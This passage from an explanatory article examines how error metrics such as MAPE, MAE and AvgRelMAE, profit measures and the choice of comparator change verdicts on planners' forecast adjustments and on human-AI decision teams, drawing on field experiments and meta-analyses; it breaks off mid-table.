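| AvgRelMAE | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → 0.90 | better |
| AvgRelMAE, 5% trimmed | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.73 | 1 → 0.89 | better |

The same 4,779 adjustments increased MAPE by 19% and reduced MdAPE by 20%. By AvgRelMAE, they improved the forecasts by 10%.

Downward adjustments improved forecasts by a wide margin under every metric. The direction of the effect depended on the metric only for upward adjustments, which made forecasts worse under MAPE and MAD/Mean, made no difference under MASE, and made forecasts better under MdAPE, GMRAE and AvgRelMAE.

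The overall result also depends on how often planners raise forecasts. At this company, 71% of adjustments were upward. If only about 53% had been upward, and the average effects of upward and downward adjustments had each stayed the same, the adjustments would have left MAPE unchanged overall. A company that judges its planners by MAPE could therefore see their results worsen in a year with many promotions, even if they judged each promotion as well as before.

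Davydenko and Fildes conclude that the adjustments improved accuracy by about 10%, and that the distributions behind MASE and MAD/Mean are too skewed to support a firm conclusion. Their case against MAPE is strong. Leaving out the most extreme 2% of percentage errors reduces the apparent damage from 9.0 points to 2.7, so most of it comes from a few forecasts. Very large percentage errors often reflect low demand that month rather than a costly mistake.

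MAD/Mean is harder to dismiss. It weights each error by its size relative to the product's average sales, which is a reasonable stand-in for cost in many companies. By this metric, the adjustments brought no gain until the researchers removed the extreme values. If those values came from products with tiny average sales, they are a side effect of the division, and removing them makes sense. But if they came from failed promotions that left a warehouse full of unsold stock, trimming removes the mistakes that cost the company most. A total in euros could help distinguish these cases, which the averages cannot do.

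The estimated benefit of upward adjustments is also small (4% by AvgRelMAE), and this metric gives relatively little weight to large losses on a few products. The records therefore support a confident conclusion about downward adjustments but not about upward ones.

### Why percentages count against upward adjustments

Raising a forecast helps when demand turns out high and hurts when it turns out low. MAPE gives each unit of error more weight when demand is low, so it understates the benefit of raising forecasts and overstates the harm. When planners lower forecasts, it overstates the benefit and understates the harm.

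Suppose the software always forecasts 100 units, and demand is 50 half the time and 200 the other half. One planner raises every forecast to 150 and another cuts every forecast to 50, though neither knows anything about demand.

| Adjustment | Demand | System error | Final error | Change in units | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to 150 | 200 | 100 | 50 | −50 | −25 |
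| Raise to 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 | +50 | +100 |
| Cut to 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| Cut to 50 | 200 | 100 | 150 | +50 | +25 |

Neither planner changes the MAE. But raising the forecast adds 37.5 percentage points to MAPE, and cutting it takes 37.5 points off.

Davydenko and Fildes found this pattern in the manufacturer's records by calculating, for each product, a rank correlation between demand and the improvement an adjustment brought, in units. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two quantities rise together. The correlation averaged 0.47 for upward adjustments and −0.44 for downward ones. The upward adjustments that left the largest errors were typically in months of low demand, when percentage errors become very large, while the worst downward adjustments were in months of higher demand.

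Scaling explains only part of the difference. AvgRelMAE does not divide by the month's demand, yet it still shows a gain of only 4% from upward adjustments, compared with 29% from downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the weaker results to optimism encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. All the metrics in the manufacturer's table show that planners are better at lowering forecasts than at raising them, but not all of them show that raising forecasts makes them less accurate.

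### Counting successes

A simpler measure is how often an adjustment reduced the error. Davydenko and Fildes found that 2,730 of the 4,779 adjustments (57.1%) did, including 66.1% of downward adjustments and 53.5% of upward ones.

A count of successful adjustments avoids part of the problem. For a given product and month, MAPE divides the system's error and the planner's error by the same number, so the smaller error stays smaller. The same is true of MASE. Except in months of zero demand, when percentage errors are undefined, both metrics therefore give the same result as MAE on whether each adjustment helped. The three metrics differ only in the weight they give each success and failure.

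But a count of helpful adjustments ignores how much each adjustment changed the error. A planner who reduces error by one unit six times and increases it by 100 units four times has a success rate of 60%. The manufacturer's records show a somewhat similar pattern when errors are measured in percentages, since most adjustments helped and MAPE still rose.

Davydenko and Fildes give a 95% confidence interval of 55.7% to 58.5% for the success rate. The calculation treats the adjustments as independent, but one promotion can affect several products, and a planner may repeat the same mistake for months, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. This could matter for upward adjustments, where the interval runs from 51.8% to 55.2% and its lower end is already close to 50%.

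In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, the largest collection of such evidence, Fildes and colleagues used a common method to analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. By their count, adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low) for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, especially when large.

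A count of products cannot show whether the gains on one half were larger than the losses on the other. The count also depends on the choice of metric, since a planner can lower the MAE and raise the MAPE of the same product, as in the two-month example at the start. The average also hides large differences. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets. These figures are presumably shares of products. If so, adjustments helped with most products in some companies and harmed most in others. A company would learn more from its own records than from the overall average.

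The studies also report different results for large adjustments. Fildes and colleagues found in 2009 that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often damaged it. Franses and Legerstee found in 2011 that experts who stayed close to the model had smaller errors. These findings can both be true, because the 2009 result is about the improvement over the system forecast and the 2011 result is about the error that remains. If the software is off by 80 units on a promoted product, a planner's large adjustment might halve the error to 40. If it is off by 10 on a steady product, a small adjustment might reduce the error to 9. The large adjustment removed far more error, but a company that ranks its planners by final error would prefer the planner with the steady product.

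### How often the metric changes the result

Reversals like the manufacturer's may be unusual. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) examines whether the choice of metric matters by reviewing the common metrics and comparing how they rank forecasting methods in a large empirical study. The differences were small, especially between metrics of the same type, such as two percentage metrics or two scaled ones. The 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues also reports that other metrics, including relative absolute error, gave the same overall results as the metrics it presents.

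This is good evidence that a method with a clear lead under one error metric will usually keep it under others. For example, the manufacturer's downward adjustments show large gains in every row of the table. A company does not need to settle the debate about metrics before letting planners cut forecasts.

Error metrics are likely to agree less about adjustments in general, though. The forecasting methods in a ranking usually forecast every series in every period, whereas planners choose which forecasts to change and in which direction. Their successes and failures then fall in months with different levels of demand, as the correlations show, so dividing by demand can change the result. Adjustments also produce many modest gains in accuracy and a few very large losses, so the median can easily show a gain when the mean shows a loss.

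Two neighbours can swap places in a ranking of many methods without changing the overall order much, but when a company compares only its planners and its software, a swap reverses the conclusion. In the manufacturer's records, MAPE and MdAPE conflict even though both are percentage metrics, and metrics of the same type should agree most closely.

In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) use one model to produce a base forecast from past data and a language model to adjust it using information such as weather or promotions. The adjustments reduced both MAE and MSE on all seven datasets of electricity prices, electricity load and retail sales, but the size of the gain depended on the metric. MSE fell by 29% and MAE by 9% for the retail sales, and by 22% and 4% for one set of electricity prices.

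Some of that gap may arise because the base forecast is a median, which is the best forecast under MAE but not under MSE. The system also uses MSE to decide which past adjustments to learn from. If it learned only to move forecasts from the median towards the mean, its MSE would fall without any new information. The reduction in MAE is smaller, but it is better evidence that the language model contributed information the base forecast lacked.

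*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* reports conflicting MAE and MAPE results for an agent tested on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route. Over 126 days, the agent's revisions improved its base forecast on both metrics, lowering MAE from 259.8 to 185.7 and MAPE from 38.1% to 18.9%. But compared with Prophet, a standard forecasting program, the agent was slightly worse on MAE (185.7 against 182.9) and much better on MAPE (18.9% against 27.3%).

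The holidays account for this. The 126 days include 20 days in four holiday periods, when ticket sales on the route drop sharply. The agent cut its forecasts based on sales from the same holidays a year earlier, and it had the lower error in all four periods. On the other 106 days, the published figures imply an MAE of about 205 for the agent and 153 for Prophet, and the agent also has the higher MAPE. Sales on the 20 holidays are so low that those days are enough to give the agent a clear lead on MAPE over the whole period. An airline would choose the agent if it cared mainly about holidays and Prophet if it cared about ordinary days, but one route and one run of 126 days are too little evidence to make either choice safe.

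### What the records leave open

Company records contain both the system forecast and the final forecast for the same product in the same month, so nobody has to guess what the software would have forecast. But planners did not choose at random which forecasts to change. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, a review and experiment on forecasting software, Feddersen (2024) notes that company case studies lack experimental controls, which makes it harder to establish cause and effect.

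Results for adjusted forecasts may therefore not carry over to the forecasts that planners left alone. At the three manufacturers, these unadjusted software forecasts were less accurate than a naive forecast by MAPE (60.5% against 37.5%) but more accurate by MdAPE (13.6% against 22.2%). So whether the planners missed an opportunity to correct the software also depends on the metric, and the records cannot show what adjustments they would have entered.

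The records also don't show whether planners improve on the software because they know something about the market or only because they are repairing poor forecasts that better settings would have prevented. Fildes and Goodwin found that companies sometimes fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of data. At the retailer, the naive forecast was more accurate on average than the software's, both for the forecasts that planners changed and for those they left alone. Fildes and colleagues analyzed six studies and found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. They also found that a statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts, so the planners had left avoidable errors in place.

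The outcome may depend on the forecast. If a company records sales rather than demand, a forecast that is too low can look accurate because the company stocks too little, sells out, and records sales close to the forecast. A planner who had raised that forecast might have increased sales, but a comparison of forecast errors would not count the extra sales as a benefit.

A company could address these problems by choosing at random which forecasts its planners may change and then comparing the results. It could also measure an outcome closer to its goals than forecast error, such as profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment on whether adjustments increase profit. According to the paper, causal evidence on that question was missing despite the many studies of accuracy.

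## Field experiments that measure profit as well as forecast error

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele compared two ways of forecasting demand at a chain of spare-parts stores. An inventory algorithm used the forecasts to decide what the stores should stock. For some products, it used the software's forecast unchanged. For the others, merchants (the employees who manage the product range) could adjust the forecast first. Allowing adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

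The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Its design determined which products were open to adjustment, which is not the case in company records. Before the experiment, the products open to adjustment and those that were not had similar margins, stock levels and supplier sizes.

### Profit gains by product margin

In the paper's web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele rank the products by gross margin, which they define as unit sales times margin per unit in the year before the experiment. They divide the products into ten groups of about 1,750. The table gives the effect of allowing adjustments, in standard deviations of product profit.

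| Margin group | Effect on profit | Verdict on adjustments | Share of total gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | +0.004 | no clear difference | 0.2% |
| 2 | −0.006 | hurt | 0.4% |
| 3 | −0.026 | hurt | 0.7% |
| 4 | −0.041 | hurt | 1.5% |
| 5 | −0.003 | no clear difference | 1.3% |
| 6 | +0.002 | no clear difference | 1.2% |
| 7 | +0.018 | no clear difference | 3.7% |
| 8 | +0.071 | helped | 8.5% |
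| 9 | +0.233 | helped | 21.0% |
| 10 (highest) | +0.495 | helped | 61.7% |

The effects of the merchants' adjustments add up to a net gain of 0.748 across the ten groups. The two highest groups account for 97% of that gain, and the three groups that lost profit lost a total of 0.073, about a tenth of the net gain. Counting groups would show no overall benefit, because adjustments helped in three, hurt in three and made no clear difference in four, though the loss in group 2 is significant only at the 10% level.

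The company knew the previous year's margins, so it could have used them to decide which forecasts to open to merchants. If these estimates held in future, opening only the top three groups would gain about 7% more than opening all ten, and merchants would have 70% fewer products to review. But the estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest group runs from about 0.21 to 0.78.

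Profit depends on accounting assumptions, such as the cost of holding stock and the value of leftover stock. Kesavan and colleagues repeated the analysis with higher and lower holding costs, without the profit from leftover stock, and with the most extreme results limited. Automation without merchants earned less in every version.

### Where squared error and profit disagree

The appendix also gives the forecasts' mean squared error for each product type, after dividing each forecast by the number of stores under review. An asterisk marks a change in squared error that is not statistically significant.

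| Products | Squared error, software alone → with adjustments | Effect of adjustments on profit |
|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 → 1.81 | clear gain |
| Low margin | 2.18 → 2.69* | close to zero |
| Growing | 5.98 → 2.35 | largest gain |
| Established | 2.26 → 2.25* | gain, from high-margin products |
| From large suppliers | 1.64 → 1.49* | gain, from high-margin products |
| From small suppliers | 3.12 → 3.04* | smaller than for large suppliers |

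The two measures agree on high-margin products and on growing products, which are new to the market. For growing products, adjustments cut squared error by 61% and also raised profit much more than they did for established products.

Profit and squared error lead to different conclusions about established products, which make up 97% of the range. Average squared error barely changed, so a company that judged merchants by it would see no reason to let them adjust these forecasts. Yet the merchants' adjustments raised profit on the high-margin half of these products by 0.118 standard deviations and lowered it on the low-margin half by only 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Squared error fell by 0.55 in the high-margin half and rose by 0.53 in the low-margin half, and these changes cancelled out because the average weights every product equally. Neither change in squared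 error is significant at the 5% level, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

Comparing products by supplier size gives a similar result. The improvements in squared error were small and nearly the same for large and small suppliers, but the profit gain was clearly larger for products from large suppliers.

Kesavan and colleagues conclude that better forecasts do not necessarily bring better profits, but this may be true only for some error metrics. Accuracy and profit mostly moved in the same direction within the high-margin and low-margin halves of the products, so a metric that weighted products by margin might have tracked profit quite well.

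### How accurate an adjustment has to be

A merchant can know something the software does not and still make the forecast worse. The appendix works out when this happens. Let ε be the software's error (forecast minus demand) and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The final error is then ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But every change also adds its own variance, var(η). The final error varies less than the software's only if var(η) + 2cov(ε, η) is below zero, which means that

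cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

In the experiment, the variance of the adjustments was 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58 for the adjustments to reduce the variance of the error. It was −2,064.82, and the adjustments reduced the variance of the error by 1,768.48.

For a single forecast, the condition means that the merchant has to be right about more than half of the change. Lowering a forecast by 10 units reduces the error from 6 to 4 if the forecast was 6 units too high, but increases it from 4 to 6 if the forecast was only 4 units too high. On average in the experiment, about 0.87 units were warranted for every unit by which merchants moved a forecast (2,064.82 divided by 2,361.16). They went slightly too far, but scaling all their changes down to 87% would have increased the reduction in variance by only about 2%.

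Suppose instead that a merchant knows enough to halve every error but also adds random noise to the forecast. The variance of the final error is then a quarter of the variance of the software's error, plus the variance of the noise. If the noise has more than three-quarters of the variance of the software's error, the forecasts get worse despite the merchant's information.

Adjustments can also reduce mean squared error by correcting a constant bias, since the metric equals the variance of the error plus the square of its average. A simple statistical correction could do the same without a merchant. But the merchants' increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, with an average change of only 0.32 units compared with a typical change of nearly 50, so most of their contribution came from knowing which forecasts to raise and which to lower.

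These variance figures appear to use each product's total forecast rather than its forecast per store, which gives products under review in many stores more influence. Per store, the average squared error across the high-margin and low-margin halves fell by only about 5%. The condition also applies only to the variance of the error, so meeting it does not guarantee a lower MAE or a higher profit.

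### An earlier experiment with the opposite result

Kesavan and Kushwaha published another field experiment in 2020, in which merchants' vetoes of an algorithm's recommendations lowered profit. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how a car-parts retailer used the algorithm to flag underperforming products for removal from its stores. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. For 12 months, the company followed their vetoes on more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Profit was 5.77% lower in the stores where it followed them.

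For growing products, however, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of the parts were mature or in decline. The researchers attribute the gain on growing products to merchants' ability to ask suppliers about new parts, for which an algorithm has little sales history. During a car's warranty period, dealers handle the repairs and buy parts directly from the original manufacturers, who therefore learn early which parts are selling. The larger gains for products from large suppliers in the 2025 experiment are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

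Both experiments measured profit and compared merchants with automation alone, so neither the metric nor the comparator explains why the results differ. But the merchants had different tasks. In 2020, they could overrule the algorithm's final decision, but only by keeping a product it had selected for removal. The algorithm had already rated every product they considered as a poor performer. Their vetoes may have reflected the same optimism as the upward adjustments in company records. In 2025, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, and the algorithm still made the stocking decision.

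This suggests that companies do better to ask people for information than to let them veto decisions. But the experiments also covered different products at different times, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly. Their most consistent finding is that merchants add value on new products.

### Price cuts that increased sales but not profit

Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, has tested human overrides of prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that sets a discount for each product in each country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers can override it, but only by lowering the price, and they propose the same discount for every country. At the time, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

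The researchers ran two experiments in which the company blocked overrides for randomly chosen clusters of products. A 15-day pilot with about 32,000 products in 12 countries covered only the half of the overrides that the company's software expected to do worst. A 13-day experiment then covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. The table shows what blocking did to products that would otherwise have had an override. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

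| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: weaker half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Whole range: all overrides | −39% | −38% | −13%* |
| Whole range: weaker half | −27% | −21% | +11%* |
| Whole range: stronger half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

In the pilot, the managers seriously reduced profit, but a company that judged them by sales or revenue would have concluded that they were doing very well. Their discounts attracted many buyers but left too little margin on each sale.

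The figure of 237% is the change in profit divided by the size of the profit that these products would have made with the managers' prices. That profit was negative in one half of the pilot's products and small compared with the change, which makes the percentage look very large, just as low demand inflates percentage errors in some months. In the larger experiment, blocking the weaker half of the overrides, which Huelden and colleagues selected in the same way, brought a gain of only 11%, which could be due to chance. The estimated effect of blocking weak overrides therefore has the same direction in both experiments but a very different size.

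For the stronger half, blocking reduced profit by 32%, so those managers' discounts helped on every measure. Huelden and colleagues propose using the software's prediction to block weak overrides and allow good ones. This would suit a company that cares mainly about short-term profit. But managers also cut prices to clear excess stock when a fashion fades, and two weeks of profit may not include the cost of storing or disposing of unsold clothes. The length of the test can therefore affect the conclusion as much as the choice between revenue and profit.

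### Stock and service levels

Most companies cannot run experiments on this scale, but many record how much stock they hold and how often they run out. Boylan and Syntetos (2006), in *Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand*, distinguish metrics of forecast error from "accuracy-implication" metrics, which measure whether a company meets its goals for stock and customer service. Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan (2010), in *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics*, applied both kinds to adjusted forecasts of drug sales. They argue that anyone who uses a forecast to manage stock should always evaluate its effect on stock as well as its accuracy, because earlier research found no direct relation between forecast accuracy and the efficiency of inventory systems.

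These metrics can still fail to settle whether human oversight helps. Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim (2016), in *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels*, studied spare parts at the European logistics operation of an electronics manufacturer. Its managers adjusted order-up-to levels, the targets to which the company refills its stock. The researchers simulated what would have happened without these adjustments, using two classes of product and two ordering rules.

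For the higher-priority products under one ordering rule, the adjustments reduced the value of the stock by 3.2%, from €750,397 to €726,701. But the fill rate, the share of demand that the company could meet from stock, fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. If holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, the company saved about €5,900 annually. Whether that was worth the extra unmet demand depends on the cost of a missing part, which the researchers had no data on.

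The paper counts a result as an improvement only if stock fell without harming service, or service improved without extra stock. Only one of its four simulated comparisons clearly meets this standard, with 0.6% less stock and no visible change in service. In the other three, one measure improved while the other got worse. The paper's conclusion that human intervention brings a small advantage is therefore stronger than its own rule supports.

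In *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement*, accuracy and profitability led to the same conclusion. The study fed forecasts into a model that sets how many products to place at each point of sale. Integrating people's judgment into the statistical forecasts improved accuracy in all scenarios and was more profitable than restricting their adjustments.

### When forecasting too low costs more

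Many forecasters consider errors in one direction more costly than errors in the other. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters for *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), and according to Fahimnia and colleagues, 63.9% of forecasters considered forecasting too low the more expensive mistake. A shop that runs out of stock may lose the customer as well as the sale, but it can usually sell surplus shampoo the next month.

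Unequal costs change the best amount to stock. Suppose each missing unit costs u and each surplus unit costs o. Stocking one more unit saves u if demand turns out to be higher, and costs o if it does not. It is worth adding units until the expected saving equals the expected cost. At that point, the probability that the stock covers demand is

u / (u + o).

If the two costs are equal, the result is 50%, and the best amount is the median, as under MAE. A cost ratio of three to one gives 75%, as in the earlier example of a company that should stock 40 units.

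The formula can also be used to work out the relative costs that a service target implies. The retailers that supplied data to Fahimnia and colleagues aimed to cover demand 98.5% of the time. For a company balancing the costs of shortage and surplus, that target makes sense only if a missing unit costs about 66 times as much as a surplus one. For a target of 85%, the lowest the researchers had seen in this industry, the ratio is about 6.

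A planner who builds such a target into the forecast will look inaccurate. In the same example, with demand between 10 and 50, a forecast of 30 has the lowest expected MAE, 10 units. A forecast of 49.4, which covers demand 98.5% of the time, has an expected MAE of 19.4. By MAE, this planner is almost twice as bad as one who forecasts 30, even if stocking 30 would lose the company far more money.

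Fahimnia and colleagues think this confuses two tasks. In their view, a forecast should describe likely demand, and a company should consider service targets afterwards, when it plans how much to order. Other departments use the same forecast for production and purchasing, so an inflated one misleads them. Inflating the forecast can also lead the company to add a safety margin twice. At the electronics manufacturer, for example, managers who adjusted the software's stock targets also considered a second figure, which for higher-priority parts was 19 weeks of forecast demand, including 8 weeks of safety stock. If a planner raised the forecast from 10 parts a week to 12 for safety, this figure would rise from 190 parts to 228, even though the 190 already included safety stock.

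People can also change stock targets for reasons that belong in the forecast. Managers at this manufacturer often justified such changes by saying that demand was rising or falling. Syntetos and colleagues compared these perceived trends with sales over the preceding 24 weeks and found that about a fifth of those for higher-priority parts were wrong. In *Inventory – forecasting: mind the gap*, Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues (2022) find a similar division in research, where work on forecasting often ignores the stocking decision and work on stock often assumes that demand is already known.

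The case for separating the tasks is strong where a company has both a forecast and a later planning step. If the forecast directly determines the stock, the planner has nowhere else to allow for the cost of running out, and MAE is a poor test of the planner's work. But an evaluator should not assume that a high forecast reflects a sensible view of costs. Fahimnia and colleagues tested 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, and found that high service targets led to more overforecasting during promotions. They found no compelling evidence that perishability mattered. Surplus perishable goods often go to waste, so forecasters who were weighing the costs should have been more cautious about them.

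## Experiments on people working with AI: how the comparator changes the verdict

The retail experiments compared people's changes with what the software would have done alone. Researchers who study people working with AI often compare the pair with the person alone, which can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a person alone decides 70% of cases correctly, an AI alone 85%, and the person with the AI's advice 80%. One researcher could correctly report that the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the person alone, and another that the person lowered it by 5 compared with the AI alone. We usually need the second comparison to evaluate oversight, because it shows whether the person improves on the AI's decisions.

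The right comparator is whatever the organization would otherwise do. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the AI alone is not an option, and the person alone is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to buy the AI. If the law requires a reviewer for an AI already in use, the useful comparison is between different ways of reviewing.

### The same 370 results against four comparators

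Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. A paper qualified only if it reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effects because many tested several conditions or outcomes.

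The outcomes included accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers put them on a common scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A 10-point gain in accuracy is a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 20 points, and a g of 1 if it is 10 points. The size of g therefore depends on how much participants differ from one another, regardless of how much harm their errors cause.

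An earlier version of the paper used a ratio of average performances, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published file of referees' comments and replies. The size of the difference a ratio shows depends on whether it compares accuracy or error rates. In the example above, the pair's accuracy is 6% lower than the AI's (80 against 85), but its error rate is 33% higher (20 against 15). Hedges' g gives the same effect size for both.

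The table shows the pooled results. A positive number means the pair did better than the comparator, and an asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Comparator | All 370 effects | AI stronger alone (249) | Person stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30* | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
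| Worse of the two | +1.14 | +0.76 | +2.05 |

Some cells that should match, such as −0.53 and −0.54, differ slightly because each row comes from a separate statistical model.

The paper's main result is −0.23, which means that the pairs did worse on average than the better of their two members. This does not directly measure whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. That comparison is in the row for the AI alone, where the average is +0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.62). This average combines a large gain where the person was stronger with a clear loss, of about half a standard deviation, where the AI was stronger. The loss is the more relevant figure, because an organization would normally consider running an AI unattended only if it outperformed people.

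The comparator also affects which tasks look suited to collaboration. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, pairs did worse on decisions, where they chose between options or gave a number (−0.27), and better when they created something open-ended, such as a text (+0.19, though with only 34 effects this gain could be due to chance). Compared with the person alone, pairs gained more on decisions (+0.65) than on creation (+0.52), although that difference is not statistically significant.

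The comparator can also change whether a person and an AI working together win most comparisons. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat the AI alone in 165 of 315 comparisons (52%), but beat whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, in 140 (44%).

One experiment in the meta-analysis shows why it matters whether people or the AI are more accurate. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time without the AI and 69% with it. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time without it and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible but untested, and people may have had little to add on the hotel reviews simply because they did little better than chance on their own.

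These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. For the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, the researchers attribute about 98% of the variation between effects to something other than sampling error. That comparator is also slightly too demanding when the two perform about equally well, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate true performance.

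### A reanalysis and an update

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They recoded all 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 studies gave such feedback. The pooled effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two working alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

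The gap between effects with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its advice (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). But only 24 effects combined explanations with feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues' results are a good reason to test feedback, but they do not yet show that it makes people better overseers.

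Another objection is that the evidence is old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect for studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that human-AI pairs were catching up with the better of the two working alone.

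The largest set of newer experiments does not support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis in which AI agents find papers, read them and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

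Only 171 of the 1,955 effects (9%) come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on the AI. The two averages therefore come from largely different experiments, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis used the same 370 effects for every comparator.

In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the person alone. This can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, so the figures of +0.64 and +0.53 may be too high. Neither meta-analysis found a clear pattern of this kind when the comparison was with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

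Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over the person alone when the generative AI explained its output. This may be consistent with the loss Berger and colleagues found for explanations without feedback, because the comparators differ. If explanations persuade people to follow a stronger AI more often, the pair will do better than the person alone, even if it does worse than the AI alone.

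### Counting good and bad advice

To find out why a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, researchers often count how often people accept or reject its advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. It also describes two measures by Schemmer and colleagues that account for the person's decision before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's answer when it is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

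We can apply these counts to the example from the start of the section. Suppose the 100 cases are yes-or-no decisions about scans, and the person and the AI first decide separately. They agree on 65 scans and are right on 60 of them. They disagree on the other 35, with the AI right on 25 and the person right on 10. This gives the AI its 85% accuracy and the person 70%.

Two hypothetical reviewers start with these same initial answers. The cautious one follows the AI in 24 of the 35 disagreements, accepting 17 of its 25 correct answers and 7 of its 10 incorrect ones. The trusting one follows it in 30, accepting 20 correct answers and all 10 incorrect ones. Both reviewers end up with 80% accuracy.

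Judged by the counts, the trusting reviewer seems to rely on the AI too much, since 10 of their 15 mistakes in the disagreements came from accepting bad advice. Yet the same reviewer would have scored 85% by following the AI every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research. Human-AI pairs that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, but by the counts, most of their loss comes from accepting its mistakes.

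The counts can mislead because they are based on how each choice turned out. If an AI is right 9 times out of 10 on a certain kind of case, it makes sense to follow it every time, yet following it on the one case it gets wrong counts as over-reliance. The counts also treat a near toss-up between the person and the AI the same as a case where one of them was far more likely to be right.

### A benchmark for the best use of advice

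Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's initial answer and the AI's. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI.

The calculation starts with the rational baseline, which is the best score possible by always following the same source. In the example, this baseline is 85, the AI's own score.

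The rational benchmark is the best score available from choosing case by case whether to follow the AI or the person. Suppose 24 of the disagreements concern sharp scans, where the AI is right 22 times, and 11 concern blurred scans, where the person is right 8 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp scans and the person on blurred ones, and scores 60 + 22 + 8 = 90. Combining the person and the AI can therefore add at most 5 points to the baseline.

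Even this ideal decision-maker accepts two incorrect answers from the AI and rejects three correct ones, which the usual counts would record as over-reliance and under-reliance.

The next comparator is the best expected score someone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as a given reviewer does. The cautious reviewer follows it in 24 disagreements, the same number as the ideal decision-maker, so the best score is again 90. The trusting reviewer follows it in 30. Anyone who follows it that often has to accept its answer on 6 of the blurred scans, which lowers the best expected score to 87.3.

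The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

| | Cautious reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the reviewer follows the AI | 24 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| Rational benchmark | 90 | 90 |
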